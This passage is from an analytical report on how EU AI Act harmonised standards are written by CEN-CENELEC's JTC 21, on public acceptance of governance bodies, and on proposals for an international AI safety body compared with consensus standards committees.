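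Neither judgment decided who should write the standards. The available counts of JTC 21's members conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

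Both figures could be accurate, because they probably cover different people. The Commission had access to the full list in January 2025 and said that it contained more than 200 experts, so the campaign group had missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, the roughly 79 corporate participants it found would be part of a corporate majority only if at least 22 of the missing people also worked for companies or consultancies. The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because people who care about diversity are more likely to answer a survey about it, and the Commission's reply gave no response rate.

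The categories matter at least as much. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with companies because companies are often their clients. The questionnaire had an "independents" category, which a self-employed consultant might well tick. Moving eight of the 143 people from one side to the other would have reversed the majority. Membership may also have changed between the two counts, since the EU was paying for more civil society experts to join.

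Corporate Europe Observatory's count is a little more persuasive, because the Commission itself acknowledged in January 2025, two months before the questionnaire, that industry supplied most of the participants. But neither count measures influence, and an expert who edits the draft every week has more influence than ten who only receive the emails.

Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement because the evidence is private. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The membership list on that platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Publishing the experts' names and employers, and the clients of those who are consultants, would settle most of the disagreement.

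Some evidence suggests that large technology companies do not simply run JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Campaigners have pointed out that the committee held its February 2024 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, but this is weak evidence of company control, because Ireland's standards body chose the venue and the next plenary took place at the university in Bath.

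### The cost of taking part

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be absent from standards committees. The European Commission gave these yearly averages, which cover all their work on standards and not just AI:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads a working group |
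| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

The total is about €4.2 million a year for machinery, toys, batteries, construction products and everything else that European standards cover. Without this money, consumers would probably have no experts in most of JTC 21's working groups. But the trade unions' share would pay for perhaps four or five full-time specialists across the whole economy, and a large AI company could assign that many to JTC 21 alone.

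The Commission says that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but its 2025 evaluation of the system found that they still struggled with the length of the process, the cost of participation and the governance of standards bodies. They also had difficulty contributing to international standards and saw fragmented participation at national level as a handicap. National bodies cast the votes, so ANEC can argue in every working group in Brussels and still lose if no consumer sits on the national committees that decide how countries such as Poland and Spain vote.

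At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that people with disabilities face accessibility barriers as well as financial ones to taking part in standards work, according to EESC (2026), a summary by the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society. Some of the intended users of accessible technology could therefore find it hard to help write its standards.

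The Commission argues that interested people can always register with their national body and ask to take part, which gives them access to the minutes. This is an advantage over CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee, where outsiders need an invitation. But anyone who joins must accept CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules, which say participants should not share working documents outside the process or, without consent, reveal who said what or whom another participant works for. Campaigners who join are therefore in much the same position as CAEP's observers.

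### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Before it complained, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who employed the experts. Yet several of its officials could log in to the committee's folders, where CEN-CENELEC uploads minutes after each meeting. The Commission was presumably distinguishing between being able to read a document and holding it. The campaigners could have asked for a formal review of this answer but did not.

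By then they had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. They argued that if harmonised standards were part of EU law, the rule of law should also govern how they are written, and that the Commission should impose rules like those for its own expert groups, requiring balanced membership, declarations of interests and public minutes. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", which seemed hard to reconcile with the duty of detailed monitoring.

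In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of a standard, but maintained that it could not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard met the law's requirements. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems, but do not write the text or vote.

On secrecy, the European Commission argued that the Public.Resource.Org ruling applies only to standards that have become part of EU law, which happens when the Official Journal cites them. In the Commission's view, drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, so the ruling gives the public no right to see them. The Commission also said it had to refuse access because releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It added that anybody can read and comment on a draft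 during the public enquiry.

This may be a sound reading of the judgment. Anjinho herself wrote in an April 2026 letter that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). But the argument would look odd anywhere else in lawmaking. A bill has no legal effect before it passes either, and people want to read it because it can still change. The commercial point is also much stronger for drafts than for the other documents, which nobody buys. Someone who has read a nearly final draft for free might not buy the standard.

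The Commission had a better argument against applying expert-group rules to JTC 21. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which companies that make AI systems could not do. The rule would therefore exclude many of the people who know how the systems work. That is a good reason to let experts with conflicts of interest take part, but it doesn't justify hiding whom they work for. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

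Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that the standards go through a meaningful review of their substance, and that the Commission was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office led with the criticism, under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

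The Ombudsman has no power to investigate private associations, so she could examine only whether the Commission had supervised CEN and CENELEC properly. Her finding therefore does not establish that JTC 21 behaved well. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which itself has limited power over the standards bodies. After a 16-month complaint, the campaigners who wanted the minutes obtained only a suggestion that the Commission encourage the standards bodies to publish more.

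### Delays and the shortcut of October 2025

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. These were basic faults to find so late, but the committee's job was difficult because it had started before legislators agreed on the Act and few of its members had experience of turning fundamental rights into something a company can test.

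In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups reviewed them. If a standard passed the vote at the public enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a separate formal vote. The first draft, on quality management, went to public enquiry that October.

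Both shortcuts reduce participation. A small drafting group favours people who can drop their other work, and it moves decisions out of the larger working groups where consumer and labour experts had seats. Skipping the formal vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text. Their only vote comes before they know how the committee will handle the enquiry comments, so they cannot vote against the final version if they dislike the result.

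There was still a decent case for hurrying. Without harmonised standards, companies would have had little idea of how to meet the Act's requirements, and small companies would have suffered most. The consumer group ANEC called timely delivery important in its position on reforming the system, but insisted that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

Delays in the standards affected the law itself. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were not ready. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Elected politicians made the decision themselves, but a private committee's slow progress gave them a strong reason to postpone protections they had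 already enacted.

When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited in the Official Journal any of the standards requested for the AI Act. In her decision that November, Anjinho still wrote that harmonised standards "will play a key role" in carrying out EU legislation.

JTC 21 is not unusually slow. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average and that its October 2026 proposal would cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies rely on interim documents while a full standard is being developed. It would also strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Speed and wider participation conflict, since hearing more people usually takes longer.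 In December 2026, small-business groups asked for stronger representation than the proposal offers (Small Business Standards, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

### What public authorities can do about a bad standard

The Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard. It plans to have its own staff check the AI standards against criteria it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. For instance, a standard must fit the legislation, be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that other people could repeat with the same result. Staff using these criteria will spot a vague standard more easily than an unjust one, because a bias test can be clear and repeatable and still allow more discrimination than most people would accept.

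The power to refuse a standard is also awkward to use. The Commission cannot rewrite a standard, so if it finds a serious fault after years of work, it must send the text back and leave companies without guidance until it is fixed. The later a standard arrives, the more tempted the Commission may be to accept it even if it is merely adequate. The officials who attend JTC 21's meetings are meant to prevent this by raising problems early, but they may also find it harder to reject a text they helped to shape, even if they wrote none of it.

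Once a standard has been cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. This gives elected politicians a more direct way to challenge a standard than they have at ICAO. But the Commission is judging a standard it has already approved, and a private person harmed by the standard cannot lodge an objection. She would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so, or find a lawsuit in which a court has reason to interpret the text.

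Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance. Representatives of the member states vote on them in a committee, so it is much clearer who is responsible for the result.

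In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, although the standards were already late. It preferred to wait, or to fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its October 2026 proposal describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback", which suggests it still wants the standards bodies to do most of the drafting. That is understandable, because officials who wrote the specifications would need the same industry experts and would take the blame for mistakes.

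The legal status of harmonised standards has become uncertain, and *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists this among the reasons for the reform. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and stands to gain from the proposal. Consumer and disability groups disagree about how far the reform should go. ANEC wants to strengthen the present system with clearer requests from the Commission and a permanent team of specialists from several fields to assess the standards. At the March 2026 hearing, Moledo del Río argued that the EU should stop outsourcing harmonised standards and give the work to an accountable body with balanced representation.

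## Which kinds of body people accept

Hardly anyone has asked the public whether private committees should keep writing Europe's harmonised standards. Researchers have instead asked people about better-known organisations, such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and about imaginary ones. Their work suggests that people care how an organisation makes decisions as well as what it achieves. There is much less evidence on whether people want experts in charge.

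### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers usually ask people how much confidence they have in an organisation. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, preferred "confidence" to words such as "approval" because it captures a general faith in an institution, which can persist after an unwelcome decision. The word also doesn't refer to democracy, effectiveness or fairness, so researchers can test whether those qualities increase confidence.

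But confidence is an imperfect measure of perceived legitimacy. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, note that someone could be confident that Stalin's regime would perform its duties without thinking that it used its authority properly. A passenger might trust ICAO to prevent crashes but doubt that it should decide how much airlines pay for their emissions. Anderson and colleagues therefore asked whether an institution served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions. The second question comes closer to measuring whether people think an institution has the right to rule, although they might say yes only because they can't think of a better body.

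Ordinary surveys also can't easily show why people accept an organisation. If a survey finds that people who think the UN is fair also trust it, they may trust it because they think it is fair, or they may assume it is fair because they already like it. Experiments avoid this problem by showing different descriptions to randomly chosen groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions must be the cause.

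### Openness, speed and results

In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. A control group rated its confidence in each from 0 to 10 without further information. Everyone else first read one favourable statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. About 820 people read each type of statement.

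| Quality tested | What the statement described | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic performance | Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Technocratic procedure | Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Democratic procedure | Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Fair performance | An equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Technocratic performance | Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
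| Fair procedure | An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Half a point out of ten is about as large as the difference between the control group's confidence in the UN Security Council and its confidence in the IMF.

The order of the six qualities is less reliable, because Dellmuth and colleagues compared each statement with no statement, not with the other statements, and most of the differences between the statements' effects are small. The safest conclusion is that procedure and results both matter, so ICAO cannot assume that safe flying alone will make people accept whatever it does.

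The experiment also reveals little about expertise. Dellmuth and colleagues define technocratic procedure as including efficiency and expert knowledge, but their statement described only efficiency. People who like an organisation to make decisions quickly may not care whether engineers or diplomats make them.

Five of the six statements had a significant effect on confidence in the IMF, only the two democratic ones did for the UN's security work, and none did for its climate work. This variation suggests that people weren't simply gaining confidence in an organisation because they had read something pleasant about it. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people knew less about the IMF and so reacted more to new information. If that is right, a single sentence might easily change people's opinions of ICAO or ISO, which are probably even less familiar.

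### Who has a seat

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) used three experiments to test whether people want outside organisations involved in climate negotiations. The experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are not a representative sample of the public.

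In the first experiment, participants chose a five-member national delegation to a climate conference. Most picked two or three government representatives and filled the other places from outside organisations. Some participants had first read that negotiations should be transparent and representative, and others that they should be effective, but this made no difference to their choices.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a delegation of officials only, and others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and the ability to reach a good agreement. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated scientists, environmental groups and officials about equally, according to a summary by Gampfer. This is the closest any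 of these experiments comes to comparing expertise with participation, and neither had a clear advantage. The comparison is limited, however, because giving a scientist one seat in a delegation is very different from letting a committee of specialists write the rules.

The third experiment produced much larger effects. Participants' ratings of the negotiations "fell dramatically" when they learned that outside organisations would lose their seats the following year, and rose substantially when they learned that such organisations would gain seats. Gampfer's summary gives no figures. The design may explain some of the change, because participants rated the negotiations twice with only one difference between the descriptions and could probably guess what the researchers were testing.

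If the effect is real, people judge a body partly by comparing it with how it worked before. The public might therefore tolerate a body that has always excluded outsiders more readily than one that lets them in and then removes them. ICAO might provoke more anger by taking away the environmental coalition's single seat on CAEP than it has by refusing to add a second. The shortcuts that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 could have damaged confidence in the AI standards for the same reason, but only among people who heard about them.

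### Giving up a national veto

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people mind an international body that, like ICAO, can outvote their government and bypass their parliament. In February 2016 they surveyed 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of some 190 countries, a lightly disguised version of the UN climate talks. The description each respondent read varied in whether the conference decided by consensus or majority vote, and in whether its agreements took effect automatically or needed the national legislature's approval first.

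Respondents in both countries recognised that automatic implementation left their own government with less control. Only Americans thought the same of majority voting. Yet, on average, neither change significantly affected whether people thought the conference served an important role or should continue to make decisions.

This finding is encouraging for bodies like ICAO, but the estimates are imprecise. Anderson and colleagues compared the present system, with consensus and legislative approval, to one with majority voting and automatic implementation. They estimated how the switch would change the probability that people agreed the conference served an important role. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 13 in the United States, and from a fall of 15 to a rise of 3 in Germany. A collapse in public acceptance is therefore unlikely, but a German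 government could still lose noticeable support by bypassing parliament.

About 21% of American participants and 15% of German participants twice got at least one of three comprehension questions about what they had read wrong. Leaving them out did not change the main results.

People who considered the conference democratic and effective were more likely to accept it, which fits the finding that both procedure and results matter. Of those who called it democratic, 65% cited its voting rule. Those who called it undemocratic most often said that some participating countries were themselves undemocratic, and next most often that business interests dominated. ICAO could respond to the complaint about business interests by changing who attends its meetings, but changing its procedures would not make its member states democratic.

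### ICANN from inside and outside

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the system of internet addresses, including names that end in ".com" or ".uk". Like ISO, it is a private organisation that makes rules through committees of interested parties. Businesses, engineers, campaigners, academics and internet users take part in writing its policies, while governments have an advisory committee. An organisation with this structure is known as a multistakeholder body. Unlike ISO's, ICANN's decisions don't depend on votes by national members.

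For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) conducted interviews in 2018 and 2019 with 529 people who work on internet governance. They found that confidence in ICANN was highest among the people who run it. On a scale from 0 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"), ICANN's staff averaged 3.11 and its board 3.00. The wider community of participants averaged 2.45, and 62 informed outsiders, who work on internet policy but not at ICANN, averaged 2.18.

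Influence did not explain differences in confidence within the ICANN community. Government participants, despite their mostly advisory role, had slightly more confidence in ICANN than business participants, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants from Asia, Africa and Latin America had at least as much confidence as those from Europe and North America, who dominate the meetings. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's efforts to involve under-represented regions may have worked. Alternatively, people who disliked ICANN may have stopped attending. In either case, surveying participants in CAEP or JTC 21 would be a poor way to find out whether outsiders accept those bodies' work.

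Jongen and Scholte also asked about other internet bodies, two of which offer the closest available comparison between a private standards organisation and an intergovernmental one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open group of engineers that writes technical standards for the internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states, and it writes telecommunications standards.

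| Organisation | Role of governments | Confidence among ICANN insiders (0–4) | Confidence among informed outsiders (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | No formal role | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| ICANN | Advisory | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | Take part in a UN forum alongside others | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| ITU | Main decision-makers | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Both groups had much more confidence in the IETF, which is run by engineers, than in the ITU, an intergovernmental agency, but neither group was neutral. The insiders had chosen to work in a private system that has long competed with the UN for control of the internet. The informed outsiders were regular participants in the Internet Governance Forum, which may explain why they rated the forum so well. 28% of respondents said they didn't know enough to judge the ITU. The IETF, unlike ISO and CEN-CENELEC, has no national votes, so its popularity may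 not extend to them.

A separate survey covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, who were less closely involved with ICANN. They came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa, the United States and international organisations. Half of them gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest rated their confidence in it at an average of 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 3, between "not very much" and "quite a lot". That placed it fifth of 14 global bodies, narrowly ahead of the World Bank and well ahead of the IMF and FIFA.

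The World Health Organization, which relies heavily on experts and answers to states, scored substantially higher than ICANN, though this was before the Covid-19 pandemic. These leaders seem to have had no general preference between private and intergovernmental bodies, but their ratings varied somewhat by occupation. Government officials rated ICANN at 1.78 and people from civil society rated it at 1.47, so a body can satisfy the officials who deal with it while its likely critics remain less convinced.

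### Who should write the rules for AI

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war.

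When choosing between two proposals, people generally preferred safety, government authority and international rules. The purpose of the rules mattered most. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it came from governments instead of firms. These figures somewhat understate the preferences, because the two proposals were the same on any given feature in about 43% of pairs. The figures imply that when the proposals differed, about 60% of choices favoured safety over innovation and about 53% favoured government over firms.

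Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, conflicts with what the public wants. The evidence for this is good on safety but much weaker on who should write the rules. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately, so many people would probably accept a privately written rule if they thought it would protect them.

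The preference for government also depended on the country and the subject. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents overall had no clear preference when the subject was AI at work, which includes the recruitment tools that JTC 21's standards will help to regulate. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect public anger that a private committee is writing those standards.

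People preferred international rules to national ones in five of the seven countries. In China they preferred national rules, and in the United States they had no clear preference. The two governments with the most influence over AI therefore face the least public pressure for international rules.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 study by Zhang and Dafoe that did ask Americans about scientists. Respondents most trusted the military and university researchers to develop AI, and trusted government institutions less than technology companies. People can trust a company to build a product without trusting it to regulate itself, so this result may be consistent with Americans' preference for government rules in 2025. The survey also took place before ChatGPT, when few people had used such systems. It suggests that Americans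 might welcome university scientists on an AI standards committee, but not that they would let those scientists decide how much risk is acceptable.

None of these studies asked the public to choose between an intergovernmental expert body and a consensus standards organisation. The choice between governments and technology firms comes closest, but ISO is neither. People might trust ISO more than a company because many interests take part in it, or less because few people have heard of it. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not give respondents the option of rules written by scientists, the UN or an assembly of ordinary citizens.

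### Opinions about unfamiliar bodies

Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN. Presumably few have heard of CAEP or JTC 21 either. A survey question about confidence in JTC 21 would mostly measure people's feelings about the EU, AI or committees in general.

Describing the body first helps, but respondents then answer straight after reading a few neutral sentences, without hearing from anyone who opposes it. Outside the survey, they would probably learn about the body from a politician or a campaign group during a dispute. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) describes an experiment in which almost 10,000 people in three countries judged five international organisations after reading messages about them. Messages from national governments and civil society groups affected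 opinions more than messages from the organisations themselves. ICAO's statements about its own transparency would therefore probably affect its reputation less than a government's praise or a campaign group's criticism.

An imaginary body also has no history. A new AI regulator might be popular when people first read about its aims, then lose support after its first serious mistake. People might tolerate procedures in an established body like ICAO that they would reject in a new one, because they can see that aircraft rarely crash.

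Even an accurate measure of acceptance would not show that a body has the right to make rules. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found no relationship between how much inequality ICANN's participants saw in the organisation and how legitimate they considered it. But if some groups have unfairly little influence, that is still unfair even if participants tolerate it.

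Public ignorance can also protect a body's reputation. If CAEP published its members' arguments over carbon credits, it would be easier to hold to account, but more people would learn how much the industry takes part, and confidence in ICAO might fall.

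## An expert AI safety body and consensus standards compared

AI has no equivalent of ICAO yet, so any comparison with JTC 21 has to rely on proposals for one. Most of these proposals borrow from ICAO or the IAEA, and a new body that copied those organisations' structure might also have their faults.

### Proposals for an AI safety body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would set minimum standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It would certify countries rather than companies. Each national regulator would license its country's developers and data centres, and the organisation would check that the regulator did its job. Other countries could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, or refuse to sell it advanced chips. Similarly,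 the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Two of the paper's 12 co-authors worked at Microsoft, a company the standards would affect.

The best-known alternative is an "IAEA for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries followed agreed safeguards. It would grow out of the network of government institutes that already test models, and might later inspect data centres. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also suggested that national regulators could eventually block a company from releasing a risky model until it ran more tests or added protections.

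At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments would still have to decide what kind of body should do this work. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) noted in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. One candidate for the job had already asked for rules like those on nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).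 In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, also looked for precedents in the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) wanted to keep governments at a greater distance and took his model from accounting. Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, which operated as a club for about 25 years. The US securities regulator then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. Since 2001 a board has set the standards. Its members work full-time, have no ties to firms, and receive their salaries from a foundation they do not control. Public authorities can veto appointments to the board but have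 no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis proposed that a similar board write requirements for AI developers and that independent auditors check whether developers meet them.

### Writing rules, inspecting and assessing the science

These proposals combine three jobs that raise different questions about legitimacy.

| Proposal | Who would write the rules | Who would check compliance | Who would assess the science |
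|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | The organisation, with national regulators | The organisation checks countries, and companies if their government asks | The organisation would collect and share information on new risks |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Governments, through AI summits and the agency | The agency, perhaps with inspections of data centres | Government AI safety institutes and international scientific reports |
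| Independent standards board (Gadinis) | Full-time experts without ties to companies | Independent auditors | No separate body |

The people who write the rules decide how much risk others should accept. An inspector only checks whether someone has broken a rule, and a scientific panel reports what is known.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" blurs two of the agency's jobs. Under binding agreements with states, IAEA inspectors verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A separate part of the agency writes safety standards that most states are free to ignore. People who want an IAEA for AI usually have the inspectors in mind, but inspectors need rules to enforce. If the same organisation writes the rules and does the inspecting, it has a reason to overlook evidence that its rules are bad.

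### Weak points in the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history, and collects the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies do most AI research, experts disagree about the dangers, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

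Belfield argues that inspectors can get around the problem of detection by looking for chips and data centres instead of software. The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. This approach depends on dangerous models needing enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to need less of it. Running a model also takes far less computing power than creating one, so inspecting data centres would do little about a model that somebody had already copied.

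The interests of the UN Security Council's five permanent members are also further apart on AI than on nuclear proliferation or aviation safety. Trager and colleagues point out that all five want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and aircraft from crashing, which has made the IAEA and ICAO easier to govern. With AI, some of the five might use inspections to learn what their rivals' companies can do. Trager and colleagues were therefore unsure whether the organisation they proposed should belong to the UN.

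For writing standards, the lack of an agreed unit may matter most. Regulators in most countries can measure a radiation dose the same way and compare it with the same limit. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, so an AI body would have to choose the measure as well as the limit.

Hatz thinks an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, because we can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI body designed by the countries with the leading companies could easily provoke the same suspicion.

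### One rule in two committees

Suppose a test measures how often a model breaks into well-defended computer networks without human help. Under a proposed rule, a developer could release a model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts only if the developer blocks requests for attacks, checks the identity of customers who want the model's full abilities, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

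Specialists can build the test networks and count the break-ins, but choosing a threshold of 10% rather than 5% or 20% is a value judgement. A lower threshold would make it harder for criminals to attack hospitals, but it would also delay a tool that hospitals could use to find their weaknesses. The rule would in effect stop developers from publishing the weights of any model above the threshold, because people who download a model can remove its filters. Universities and poorer countries that rely on free models would lose the most.

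In an ICAO-style body, a government might propose the rule and a panel of about a dozen experts would draft it. Several of them would probably come from AI companies because, as Trager and colleagues note, a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise. Governments would comment, a council of states would vote, and the rule would take effect unless a majority of all members objected. A government that hosted a leading developer could then opt out by filing a difference. In aviation, this does limited damage because other countries can turn the aircraft away. They would find it much harder to turn away a model that people reach over the internet, so one country's refusal could undo much of the rule's effect. Trade restrictions are supposed to solve this, but Trager and colleagues accept that governments will find software harder to control than goods.

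A committee like JTC 21 couldn't ban a release, because its standards are voluntary. Legislators would first have to pass a law requiring, for example, "appropriate" safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. The European Commission would then ask for a standard, and the committee would have to decide what counted as dangerous. Experts from the leading companies might know whether their next model scored 8% or 12%, but the other members would not. If members could not agree on a 10% threshold, the easiest compromise would be to let each developer choose and justify its own. A developer could also ignore the finished standard and argue that its own methods met the law.

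| Question | ICAO-style body | JTC 21-style committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the rule? | A member state, the body itself or an international organisation | Legislators set a general requirement and the Commission requests a standard |
| Who sees the draft? | Governments and invited observers, or everyone if the body follows the IAEA's practice | Committee members, then anyone who responds to the public enquiry |
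| Who votes? | A council of states | National standards bodies, with votes weighted by population |
| Who pays? | Member governments, and the employers of the experts | Participants' employers, buyers of standards and, for some civil society groups, the EU |
| Who can read the result? | It depends on the body: IAEA standards are free online, but ICAO sells its annexes | Anyone can request a standard that EU law relies on, and otherwise people have to buy it |
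| Who can overturn it? | A majority of member states before it takes effect, or the council later | The Commission can stop recognising it, and legislators can change the law behind it |

### What a treaty body would offer

An AI body created by treaty would have a public mandate, which JTC 21's experts lack. Governments would negotiate its powers, many parliaments would vote on the treaty, and citizens would know which minister was responsible for their country's position.

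Critics can reply that the mandate would mostly strengthen governments, not parliaments. The delegates would be officials, and legislators might hear about the 10% threshold only after the vote. This is a particular concern in the United States, where, according to Gadinis, a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. An American delegate would therefore probably vote as the president wished. But Congress could require the government to submit each draft to it before the vote, whereas it has no comparable control over a private committee.

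A treaty body could also give every state an equal vote, as ICAO's Assembly does, so Barbados would have the same vote as the United States. This matters because a dangerous model can harm people in countries that had no part in developing it. Guterres said countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

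Equal votes are less useful to a government that cannot evaluate an AI model, and they may discourage powerful countries from joining. Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, whose Statute reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, while keeping other seats for states without leading developers. Giving up some equality to keep powerful countries in the body seems reasonable, provided the other states get enough money to hire their own experts, because a rule that no leading developer's government accepts would protect nobody.

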